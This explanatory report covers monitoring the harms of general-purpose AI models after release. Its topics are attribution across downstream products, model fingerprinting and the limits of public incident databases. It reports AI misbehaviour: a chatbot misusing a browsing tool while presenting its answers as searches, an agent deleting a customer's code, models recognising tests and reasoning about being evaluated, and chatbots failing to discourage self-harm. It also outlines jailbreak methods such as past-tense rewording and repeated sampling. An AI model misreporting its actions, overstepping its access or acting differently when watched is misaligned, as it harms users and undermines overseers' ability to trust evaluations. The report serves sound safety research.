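# Monitoring the Harms of General-Purpose AI Models After Release, Including Harms from Products Built by Other Firms

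## Why many harms appear only after a model is released

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of work, from answering questions to writing software, and firms other than its maker build products on it. A model used this way is called a base model, and the firm that develops it and offers it to others is the model provider. A downstream firm builds on another firm's base model, and the application or service it runs is a downstream product. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of Duolingo Max, a service from the language-learning company Duolingo that uses OpenAI's model GPT-4. When someone practises French there, OpenAI's model produces the replies. If a reply is wrong or offensive, the cause may be the model, the way Duolingo set it up, or both, and the learner cannot tell which.

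Post-deployment monitoring means gathering information after a model's release on how firms build it into products, how people use those products and what effects follow. Stein and colleagues use the term in roughly this broad sense. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines the term more narrowly. Its definition covers any measurement of an AI system, and of the parts it directly interacts with, once the system is at least partly in operation, but excludes wider effects on society.

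Before release, model providers run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and organise red-teaming, in which people or automated systems attack a model to find its weaknesses. Companies and governments rely partly on the results when they decide about a release. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped to guide, describes an "evaluation gap" between performance in tests and behaviour in the world. Poor tests cause part of this gap, but much of it comes from things that happen only after testing is over.

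### What changes after the tests

Testers can only write tests for uses they have imagined, and a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses. A firm may use the same model for homework, insurance letters and medical questions, and its users will find other uses. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

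The downstream firm can also add standing instructions, which the model receives before each user's message, and connect tools such as a web browser, a customer database or a payment system. Stein and colleagues point out that added tools can expand a system's capabilities in unpredictable ways. Tools also make it hard to test the system realistically. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, that a model working as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps, may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on or alter files and services outside the conversation. Recreating those files and services for a test can be infeasible, and running an unreleased model on the live systems risks causing the damage the test was meant to predict. OpenAI was trying to reproduce only its own employees' coding environment.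 A provider that wanted to do the same for thousands of other firms' products would first have to know what those firms had connected to the model.

Some downstream firms also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to suit their product. The provider's test results are then for a model that the product no longer runs. Bengio and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic, as a firm might reasonably want for a customer-service or companion product. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, agreeing with false beliefs and giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions, so a firm that re-ran the usual benchmarks after fine-tuning would have seen little sign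 of the problem.

Models also change after release, because providers replace and adjust them while products are running on them. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI's chatbot began using its web-browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had carried out a search, which Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking. The researchers believe that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have caught this before release, but they ran that audit afterwards. They also found that many kinds of misbehaviour varied more in frequency during a single model's time in service than between one model and the next. They acknowledge that changes to OpenAI's standing instructions and other adjustments complicate that comparison. Whatever the cause, a downstream product can start to behave differently even though the model's name has not changed.

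Some people also deliberately try to make the model fail. Providers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but models don't refuse consistently. Researchers have got past refusals by putting a harmful request into the past tense, or by writing it in a language uncommon in the training data. Repeating the same request can also work. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) sampled many answers to the same query and found that queries which usually drew a refusal could sometimes draw useful instructions. If a prompt succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A prompt that works once in a thousand tries will usually look safe in a test that runs it once, but someone who sends it a thousand times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

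The last group of harms has no single moment when something visibly goes wrong. Stein and colleagues mention job screening, where many employers may use the same few AI systems. A bias in one system can then hurt an applicant's chances at many firms, although each rejection looks ordinary by itself. A chatbot that agrees a little too readily with a troubled user may likewise never give a reply that a grader would mark as a failure. Tests that grade single answers are badly suited to finding such harms. Even in the OpenAI study, which started from real conversations, the graders labelled only the final reply. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, think that both the provider and the firm running the product may miss some incidents with diffuse effects, which would then be detected only if the people affected spoke up.

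### How much a clean test proves

Even if none of this applied, and testers could draw their cases from exactly the conversations the model would later have, they would still miss rare failures. A calculation known as the rule of three estimates how common a failure could be without appearing in testing.

If the true probability that the model fails on any one case is *p*, the probability that it passes *n* independent cases in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect score is the value of *p* that makes this equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule for groups of more than 30 patients. They were writing for surgeons, who are tempted to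 read zero complications as proof that an operation is safe.

A model that passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure may still fail about 3 times in 10,000. That is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, and the true rate could be far lower, even zero. But at that upper rate, 100 million uses would produce about 30,000 failures. To lower that upper limit to one expected failure in 100 million uses, testers would need 300 million tests without a failure. Jones and colleagues put typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, and the use of deployed models at billions of queries a day.

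Real tests give weaker assurance than this, because the rule assumes independent cases drawn from the population that matters. Ten thousand prompts written from fifty templates are closer to fifty independent cases than to ten thousand. More seriously, testers mostly write their prompts by hand, generate them by machine or pick them because they are difficult. Results on such prompts can't be used to estimate the failure rate among ordinary users, or even to put an upper limit on it. Williams and colleagues checked this on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency later changed by at least half, those tests predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance.

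Models can also distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classify complete records of the model's work as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real conversations. Signs of a test included exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called "solution.py". This ability does not prove that a model behaves better in tests. However, in tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in real traffic, and a monitoring program more often judged that such reasoning had affected the model's actions.

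Jones and colleagues try to narrow the gap by estimating how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, then extrapolating from the riskiest few to a much larger number of queries. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, an assumption that fails when new products and new uses bring different queries.

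Williams and colleagues challenge that assumption by taking real conversations with an earlier model, cutting each one off after a user's message, and having the new model write the next reply. Across about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, this method did much better than the Challenging Prompts, correctly predicting the direction of change 92% of the time on the comparable categories. For GPT-5.4, however, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same. They predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would also have only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

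The evidence has a larger gap for products built by other firms, because the main experiments left out all traffic from OpenAI's API, the connection through which other companies' software calls its models. The most realistic pre-release method in this literature has therefore been shown to work on the provider's own chatbot, but its accuracy for a tutoring app or a hospital assistant built by another firm is unknown.

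### From hazard to harm

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) sets out a lifecycle that describes how far a failure has progressed. It begins with a hazard, a condition of the system that could contribute to harm. A situation arises when the hazard is present in an outside environment where it could do damage. A situation may lead to an event, which is a near miss if it could have caused harm but did not, and a harm event if it did. Wei and Heim call hazards and situations "issues", and use "incident" only for near misses and harm events.

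A coding agent's ability to delete files without asking for confirmation is a *hazard*. Connecting the agent to a company's only copy of a working program creates a *situation*. If the agent then issues a command to delete the program, the result is a *near miss* if an engineer cancels the command in time and a *harm event* if nobody does. Something close to this harm event happened in 2025, when an agent from the software company Replit deleted all of a customer company's code. Wei and Heim include it in their list of cases.

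Other sources define "incident" differently. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies a method from safety engineering, counts only events that result in a loss, so it excludes near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes what its editors call near harm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, where only conditions around the cars prevented a collision. Laws that require firms to report incidents generally define the term more narrowly.

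Near misses are probably much more common than harm. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm events. Nobody yet knows whether AI incidents follow the same proportions. If they do, a system that records only injuries and losses misses most of the available warnings.

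One hazard in a base model can produce a separate situation in every product that exposes it. Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in a widely used model can spread to all the applications that depend on it, across several sectors at once. *Post-Deployment Regulatory Oversight for General-Purpose Large Language Models*, a paper from 2023, had already argued on similar grounds that governments should watch for harms across uses and hold upstream developers accountable for the downstream results of their decisions. This requires attribution, which means establishing which base model and version, and which firm's choices, contributed to an incident. It also requires a way to count incidents, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. If the same fault harms one person in each of two hundred products, it could be recorded as one incident or as two hundred, and a tally is of little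 use for judging the model's safety unless it is clear which method was used.

### Looking for harm and telling others

Monitoring means looking for harm. It is easily confused with reporting, which means telling someone else about the harm, for instance the model provider, a regulator or a public database. For incidents in particular, Sidhu and colleagues define monitoring as the systematic collection of data that lets an organisation detect an incident and understand why it happened.

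Monitoring and reporting can each happen without the other. A user who complains about a dangerous answer is reporting without monitoring. Such reports catch many problems that automated systems miss. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. A downstream firm might also notice that its tutoring product gives bad advice, rewrite its instructions to the model and tell nobody. Its own users would be safer, but if the fault lay in the base model, every other product built on that model could still have it.

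## Who can see what between the base model and the product

Connecting the tutoring app's bad advice with the same fault in other products depends on who holds which records. Neumann and Singh (2026) write in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each firm in the chain can usually see and control only the parts it manages, and that typically nobody can observe them all.

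### Three kinds of information

Stein and colleagues sort the information a monitor would want into three kinds, two of which concern usage. *Integration and model usage information* covers which firms build on a model, in which industries and places, and how heavily they use it. The host, which may be the model provider or a cloud company, usually has this information because its computers run the model and process the inputs and outputs. *Application usage information* covers what people do inside a particular product, such as screening CVs or seeking therapy, and which tools the model can use in that product. The downstream firm usually has this information.

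*Impact and incident information* concerns what happened to people afterwards, and no firm in the chain gets it automatically. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, distinguish a product's users from the people it affects, who may never have used it. A job applicant screened out by an AI system knows about the rejection but may not know that software was involved, or which model it used.

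Each kind of data is of limited use alone. A host might notice that hospitals had tripled their use of a model without learning that anyone was hurt, while a hospital might record the injuries without knowing which model was involved. Governments have had little data of any of the three kinds. In 2024 Stein and Dunlop wrote that most governments did not know whether their own courts or utility companies were using AI. Competition authorities could demand integration data, but mostly when examining particular mergers. Commercial sensitivity need not rule out routine sharing. Britain's statistics office, for example, continuously receives anonymised payment data from credit card companies.

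### Five ways of running a model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, gets a wrong answer and ends up in hospital. What each firm could find out depends on where the model was running.

If the chatbot is the provider's own app, as ChatGPT is OpenAI's, the same company makes the model, runs it and keeps the user's account, though it may rent the servers. It can look up the conversation, check which version of the model answered and search for similar answers given to other people. It still won't know about the hospital unless the patient or a relative gets in touch. Privacy is the main obstacle to sharing the record, since people often put personal details in these conversations and expect them to stay private. The company also has little incentive to publicise its failures.

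When the same model runs inside another firm's health app, which reaches it through the provider's API, the question and answer pass through both firms' systems. The app firm knows who the user is and will probably receive any complaint, whereas the provider may see only a request from a business customer. Stein and colleagues point out that business customers expect confidentiality from their suppliers. Hosts may still process usage data anonymously, for safety monitoring or for commercial reasons. The provider can therefore have a record of the wrong answer without knowing that it hurt anyone, while the app firm knows about the injury but can't inspect the model.

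Some products add another layer. HubSpot, which sells business software, lets customers build their own AI agents from templates, using OpenAI's models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, observes that HubSpot cannot anticipate every setting in which customers will use their agents, and that customers cannot inspect the underlying model.

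In the third arrangement, a cloud company hosts another firm's model. Microsoft, for instance, runs Mistral Large, from the French developer Mistral, on its Azure servers and offers access to app developers. Microsoft's computers process the medicine question, and the app firm knows the patient. What Mistral learns depends on its agreement with Microsoft, whose customers expect confidentiality. If the model has a fault that Mistral would have to repair, the evidence may therefore be in records that Mistral has no right to read.

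With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the app firm doesn't need to stay in contact with the model's maker. It can rent machines from Amazon or Google and run the model itself. Stein and colleagues say that a host still receives and processes usage data in this case, but a cloud company that rents out bare machines may know how much computing it sold and very little about which model ran. The app firm has the conversation, the account and any complaint, but its privacy duties to the patient and the risk of a lawsuit may discourage it from sharing them. The maker's only link to the app firm may be a licence, which gives the maker no way to learn of the injury.

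When a model runs on privately owned hardware, even a cloud company can't observe its use. A hospital might run the model on its own machines so that patient data never leaves the building, and it might keep excellent records under medical confidentiality, while a hobbyist running the same model on a home computer might keep none. Such hosts would be small and scattered, so nobody could easily collect data from them at scale. An injury to a patient would come to light only if the patient, a doctor or a court connected it with the chatbot and said so.

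### Tracing a harm to a model

Even if a report of the injury reaches an investigator, the product's name may not identify the model. Nine of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined let users choose between models from different providers, and HubSpot's software selects among OpenAI's models automatically. A complaint that gives only the product and the date could concern any of the product's models. To identify the right one, the investigator needs a log that records the model and version used for each answer.

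Firms also sometimes don't disclose which model they have built on. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat, a developer found out within hours by intercepting the product's network traffic and reading the model's name, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor's previous model had blocked this kind of inspection, and the developer thought the lack of a block this time was probably an oversight, so customers had no dependable way to identify the base model. Cursor confirmed the connection after users pressed it for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The use was properly licensed through a hosting company called Fireworks AI.

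Knowing which base model a product uses isn't enough to determine who caused a failure. Cursor said the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the computing used to train Composer 2, and its own further training for the rest. If Composer 2 deleted a customer's files, an investigator would want to repeat the task on the original Kimi K2.5. If both models deleted the files, the fault would probably lie in the base. If only Composer 2 did, the investigator would suspect Cursor's training or the way Cursor had set up the product. Open weights make this test easier, because anyone can keep a copy of the original and run it years later. With a closed model, the investigator needs the provider's help, and the provider may have withdrawn that version.

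A fine-tuned model can itself be fine-tuned again. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing open-weight models. One IBM model had 146 known derivatives in a family tree five generations deep. A fault in a model from the last generation could have entered at any step. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) faced a related problem in *Economies of Open Intelligence* when counting downloads from the same site. They could credit downloads of an adapted model to whoever adapted it or to the maker of the base model, and they considered both choices valid. Someone counting harms would need to do both, grouping them by adapter to find faults that a particular adaptation introduced and by base model maker to find faults that many products inherited.

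Other products combine several models. Neumann and Singh imagine a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed, and a database supplies their recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A separate AI service classifies the situation as a crisis, and an open-weight language model writes a reply based on that classification. The result is a formal report about a passing moment of stress. The language model may have responded as the other parts led it to, and each part might have passed its own tests.

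An investigator could replay the episode, replacing one component at a time, but would need every component as it stood that day, possibly from several firms. Sometimes the fault lies in how the components work together, so no single replacement gives a clear answer. Publishing the language model's parameters would not give the investigator everything needed, because the database, the classifier and the software connecting them could remain closed.

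### Identifiers, component lists and fingerprints

The simplest remedy is to store the exact model and version with every answer and include both in any incident report. For agents that act on other people's websites, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that each running copy of an agent, set up for a particular user, have a unique ID. The ID could also carry information such as safety certificates or a link to the person or company responsible. It could show that one agent had harmed people on several sites, or that it had split a harmful task among sub-agents. IP addresses are a poor substitute because they change and several users can share one.

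To help trace faults in a base model, the ID would also have to include the model version. It would be of little use unless websites recognised it, and thieves could steal it or use it to pick out valuable targets. Certificates can also be unreliable. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without.

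At the end of 2025, only seven of the 30 agents surveyed by Staufer and colleagues published stable identifiers and IP address ranges that a website could check. Six looked to websites like an ordinary person using Chrome. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from.

A component list would name every model, version and outside service in an AI product, much as some software firms list the code libraries they use. Public repositories give some idea of how well this might work, because developers can already declare which model theirs came from. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged, for instance because opening the file could run hidden code. They searched for the models' names elsewhere and found them in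 5,040 code repositories and 1,239 hosted apps. The flagged models also had 419 fine-tuned derivatives. One flagged model, which classifies the sentiment of a text, appeared in 449 repositories and 82 apps.

A regulator who discovered a dangerous fault in a base model would want to run a similar search. But a model's name in a repository doesn't prove that a working product uses it, and the model named most often in this study existed only for testing software. The search also matched only exact names in public code, so it would miss renamed copies and products whose code is private.

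The declarations are patchy. Laufer and colleagues found that only 67% of models had a model card, the document meant to describe a model and its risks. Where both a parent and its derivative had one, the derivative's card was on average about half as long as the parent's. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models in which 14% disclosed their training data and 32% specified a licence. Hugging Face's own records often didn't show which model another was derived from, so Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to fill in such details for the most downloaded models.

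They also found that three groups that mainly convert other people's models into more efficient formats accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. A downstream firm might therefore list the group that supplied the file and omit the model's original developer. Legally requiring firms to keep component lists would probably help, but a firm can only list what its suppliers have told it. The list would also go out of date whenever a provider changed a model without changing its name.

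Fingerprinting can help check whether one model derives from another without relying on anyone's declaration. *AdaptPrint* (2026) defines a fingerprint as a signature that identifies a model. It usually comes from the model's own characteristics, whereas a watermark is added on purpose. An examiner who has the models' parameters can compare them directly. Without them, the examiner has to send questions and study the replies. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) alters each question slightly and records how two models' replies change. If one model derives from the other, the changes should correspond. On a standard benchmark, this method outperformed earlier ones that also need no training. But *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) warns that methods based on replies alone are less reliable than methods that use the model's internals, because replies vary from one attempt to the next.

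In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used fingerprinting to check which models were behind "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. Of the 24 connections they tested, 11 failed the check and three more differed substantially from the official model. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. A firm that built a health app on such a service could report incidents in good faith but name the wrong model.

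Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint matching a different model supports the suspicion of a swap but does not prove it, and that a service that passes today may run another model tomorrow. Incident investigations usually begin after the event, so a log entry made at the time is better evidence than a fingerprint taken later, provided the firm keeping the log knew which model it was using.

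### Pooling reports by base model

These details matter because many products rely on the same few models. Nearly all the agents in the survey by Staufer and colleagues depend on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The survey does not describe a case of a harmful fault spreading from one model to many products, but the following invented example shows how such a fault could go unnoticed.

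Imagine 500 products built on one base model, each with 20,000 users. In a normal month, the model seriously harms 1 in every 100,000 users. Then an update triples that rate.

| Expected cases per month | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| In one product | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| In all 500 products | 100 | 300 |
| Reported, if 5% of cases are | 5 | 15 |

If the harms occur independently, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare events occur by chance. The probability of seeing no cases is e^−*λ*, where *λ* is the expected number. With *λ* = 0.6, about 55% of firms would see no cases in the month after the update. About one in eight would see two or more, and most of those would reasonably attribute them to chance. If only 5% of cases were reported, a typical firm would go from one report every eight years to one every three.

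A rise is much easier to detect in the pooled figures. Chance typically moves a count of 100 up or down by about 10, so a jump to 300 would be unmistakable. Even the reported cases would give a strong signal, because if the expected number were still 5, chance would produce 15 or more reports in only about 2 months out of 10,000.

Now suppose that only two in every five reports identify the base model. The expected count goes from 2 to 6, and chance would produce 6 or more about once in 60 months. An analyst checking dozens of models every month would regularly see false alarms like this. The harm and the number of reports haven't changed, but most of the signal is lost because three in five reports don't identify the base model.

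The example also assumes that the update affects every product, which makes the fault easier to detect. If the fault appeared only in 50 products that had connected the model to a particular tool, the total would rise from 100 cases to 120, and reported cases from 5 to 6, which nobody would notice. Analysts would need to know each product's tools and model version to find the affected group, and with so few reports they might still fail. A news story could also triple the number of people who report cases, even if the model had not changed.

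To interpret a pooled count, an analyst also needs to know how many people use the model. A provider can estimate this for products that use its own API, though usage logs have limits too. For an open-weight model, the nearest substitute is the number of downloads, which Longpre and colleagues describe as at best a proxy for real use. They counted at most one download per user per day, but still found inflated totals for old models because automatic software kept fetching them without meaningfully using them. Downloads can also understate use, since a firm may download a model once and serve a million people with it. If reports about an open-weight model triple, an analyst can't tell from download figures whether the model has become more dangerous in the products built on it or three times as many people are using it.

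## Public databases of AI incidents

Outsiders who want to count reports of AI harm mostly use four public databases, and nearly all of their entries began as news stories. Such databases contain only what somebody has published or volunteered, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, so they usually lack the logs that providers, hosts and downstream firms keep.

### Where the entries come from

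The AI Incident Database began in 2018 as a spreadsheet. A non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors review it. By May 2026 the database held 6,173 reports, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk by its director. The database has far fewer incidents than reports because editors file all articles about one event under a single incident ID.

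*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) excludes an event if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Editors record allegations without judging whether they are true. Near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, while one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't. This rule limits the list to real failures, but it also excludes near misses that would show which built-in safeguards work.

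Curators also choose the entries in the AIAAIC Repository by hand, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026). The name stands for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies, and the repository covers automated systems that few people would call AI. Its definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, requires a "sudden" event that "becomes public". A scoring system that quietly disadvantaged applicants for years would probably meet neither condition, though the repository might still list it as a controversy.

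The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, mostly uses software to run its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The monitor gets its material from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small language model discards stories that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event receives the majority label. Another model writes the title, summary and labels from three of the articles.

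The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system led to actual harm, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. This definition of "hazard" is much wider than that of Wei and Heim, who use the word for a condition of a particular system. The hazards dated 1 December 2026 in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* include a former OpenAI researcher's warning of collapsing asset prices and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit.

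MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database by severity, cause, type of risk and level of risk under the EU AI Act. It does not add new events. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents. The experts often disagreed about severity. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. After the researchers rewrote part of the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the agreement between the experts on every classification. But the researchers had developed the new instructions on the same ten incidents, and the experts' agreement on severity was a low standard to match. A chart that uses such labels to show rising severity calls for considerable caution.

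### Totals and growth

In the spring of 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor held 14,530 entries, 5,312 of them hazards (*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). By 1 December the OECD total had reached about 19,533. *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, a March 2026 study, used 1,478 entries from the AIAAIC Repository.

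The AI Incident Database has also been growing faster. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) covered 101 new incident IDs for August to October 2025, and Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 covered 148. By mid-November, the IDs on the database's home page had reached 1828, 210 more than at the July cut-off. The IDs slightly overstate the number of incidents because editors retire duplicates.

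### What an entry records about the model

The OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* is an entry about a downstream product, the Kumma toy.

| Information | What the entry contains |
|---|---|
| AI principles | Safety; robustness and digital security; accountability |
| Industry | Consumer goods |
| Who was affected | Children |
| Kind of harm | Bodily injury and psychological harm |
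| What the AI was doing | Conversing with users, as a chatbot |
| Product maker | No field; the summary names FoloToy |
| Base model | No field; the summary names GPT-4o |
| Model provider | No field; OpenAI does not appear |

Someone using these fields could find consumer products that harmed children, but not products built on GPT-4o. A text search for "GPT-4o" would find this entry but miss any whose summary said only "ChatGPT technology" or "an AI chatbot". The summary names the model only because journalists did, and it doesn't give the exact version. The label is also debatable, because the software classified the event as an incident involving direct harm, while its own explanation refers to *potential* injury.

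The AI Incident Database has better fields for this purpose. Editors can list a developer, a deployer (whoever operated or chose the system) and the "implicated systems", which include named models. For a toy like this, they could enter both FoloToy and OpenAI as developers and GPT-4o as a system. But the developer field wouldn't show which of them supplied the base model. Atherton and McGregor also don't require editors to fill in the systems field for older records. The database's pages list companies that appear in the same incidents, but the handbook warns readers not to infer a business relationship from that.

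Researchers who use the data often simplify it further. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors. It linked each incident to the system's provider and deployer and left out suppliers of components such as a base model. Including those suppliers didn't change the study's results, but it would matter much more to someone trying to find every product that inherited a particular fault.

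### One fault in many products

Merging reports is hard even when they concern a single event. The OECD's software turns each new summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the ten existing summaries with the most similar numbers. It then uses a language model to determine whether any of them describes the same event as the new one. The system gathers articles for four days after an event first appears, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as separate events. For example, coverage of a lawsuit filed six months after an injury could easily produce a second entry.

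One entry for 1 December 2026 wrongly combines a British test, in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network, with real attacks on Canadian government services. The software labelled this entry an incident, and its explanation treats the break-in to the simulated network as realised harm. Another entry for that date appears to describe the same Canadian attacks again.

Editors of the AI Incident Database search by hand for existing records that match a new report. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that would suggest likely matches for them to check. The editors label a distinct incident a "variant" if it involves the same system as one already recorded and has substantially similar causes and harms.

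It is unclear whether that category would cover one base model used in many products. The handbook treats an AI system as the whole setup in which the AI works, including its interface, tools and human operators. On that reading, a tutoring app and a toy are different systems even if the same model generates their replies, so an editor could reasonably record harms from the two products as unrelated incidents. The only link between the records would then be a shared model name under "implicated systems".

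Suppose a base model gives dangerous dosing advice through six health apps and 30 people are injured. A hospital would want to count 30 injuries, a regulator deciding which firms to contact would count six products, and an engineer looking for the cause would count one fault. A database could serve all three by recording the people harmed, the product and the suspected fault separately. A database built from news stories would include only the cases journalists reported, perhaps two of the 30.

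### Why a count is not a rate

The number of entries depends on more than how dangerous AI is. Roughly:

entries = uses × harms per use × share of harms that become entries

*AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, from the trade publication Help Net Security, gives 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. These counts alone can't show whether harm per use rose or fell, because that also depends on how much use grew and what share of harms the database recorded. If use doubled and that share stayed the same, harm per use fell by about 22%. If use doubled but the share halved, because journalists had lost interest in chatbot stories, harm per use rose by 55%.

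Press attention can move the last term in either direction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, notes that public interest in AI increases reporting, while familiarity makes each failure less newsworthy. Its authors suspect that growing underreporting is by far the larger effect, though they base this on judgement, not measurement.

The OECD tries to adjust for press interest by dividing its count by the number of all AI news events. In a presentation, the OECD (2026) reported that incidents were rising while their share of AI news stayed stable. In December 2026, the monitor's home page stated that the share had fallen. Neither figure measures harm per use. The share would fall if newspapers ran more stories about AI companies' profits, even if the products had not changed.

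The number of incidents recorded also depends on editors' effort. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. They were added because Atherton had noticed reports of faked election videos there and worked backwards through local coverage, not because incidents had suddenly increased. The database also relies on a small group of volunteers. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, or 84%. If a few of them stopped, the count could fall even if incidents were just as frequent.

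The Kosovo search is also evidence that English-language coverage misses many incidents. In the previous quarter, Atherton had searched Balkan news and fact-checking services and found unrecorded cases from 2023 and 2024, including faked videos of local doctors selling medical products (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Similar searches in other languages would probably find more, so comparisons between countries are nearly meaningless for now.

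Public databases are least likely to record private and slow harms. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that a harm must pass before it becomes an entry. Someone must be able to detect the harm and recognise that AI was involved. A record must survive and reach a person willing to report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition. If each of these six filters let through half of the harms that reached it, only one in 64 would become an entry. A robotaxi crash passes most of them easily. As an example of a harm likely to go unrecorded, Mengesha and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model in a country where English isn't spoken. The model penalises people from certain postcodes until its owner replaces it, and nobody identifies the pattern.

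### Estimating harm per use

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to analyze trends in incident data. An analyst first writes a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, what event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates the total harm and the total exposure for two periods. The trend is "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling. Two other categories cover falling exposure, and "unclassifiable" covers cases where the evidence is too weak.

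Their main example is conversations in which people in the United States sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated in how many of these the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. No count of such conversations exists, so they started from estimates of weekly users and OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. They then applied OpenAI's published rates of undesired replies from its models, which were about 60% until July 2025 and fell to about 8% by the end of that year.

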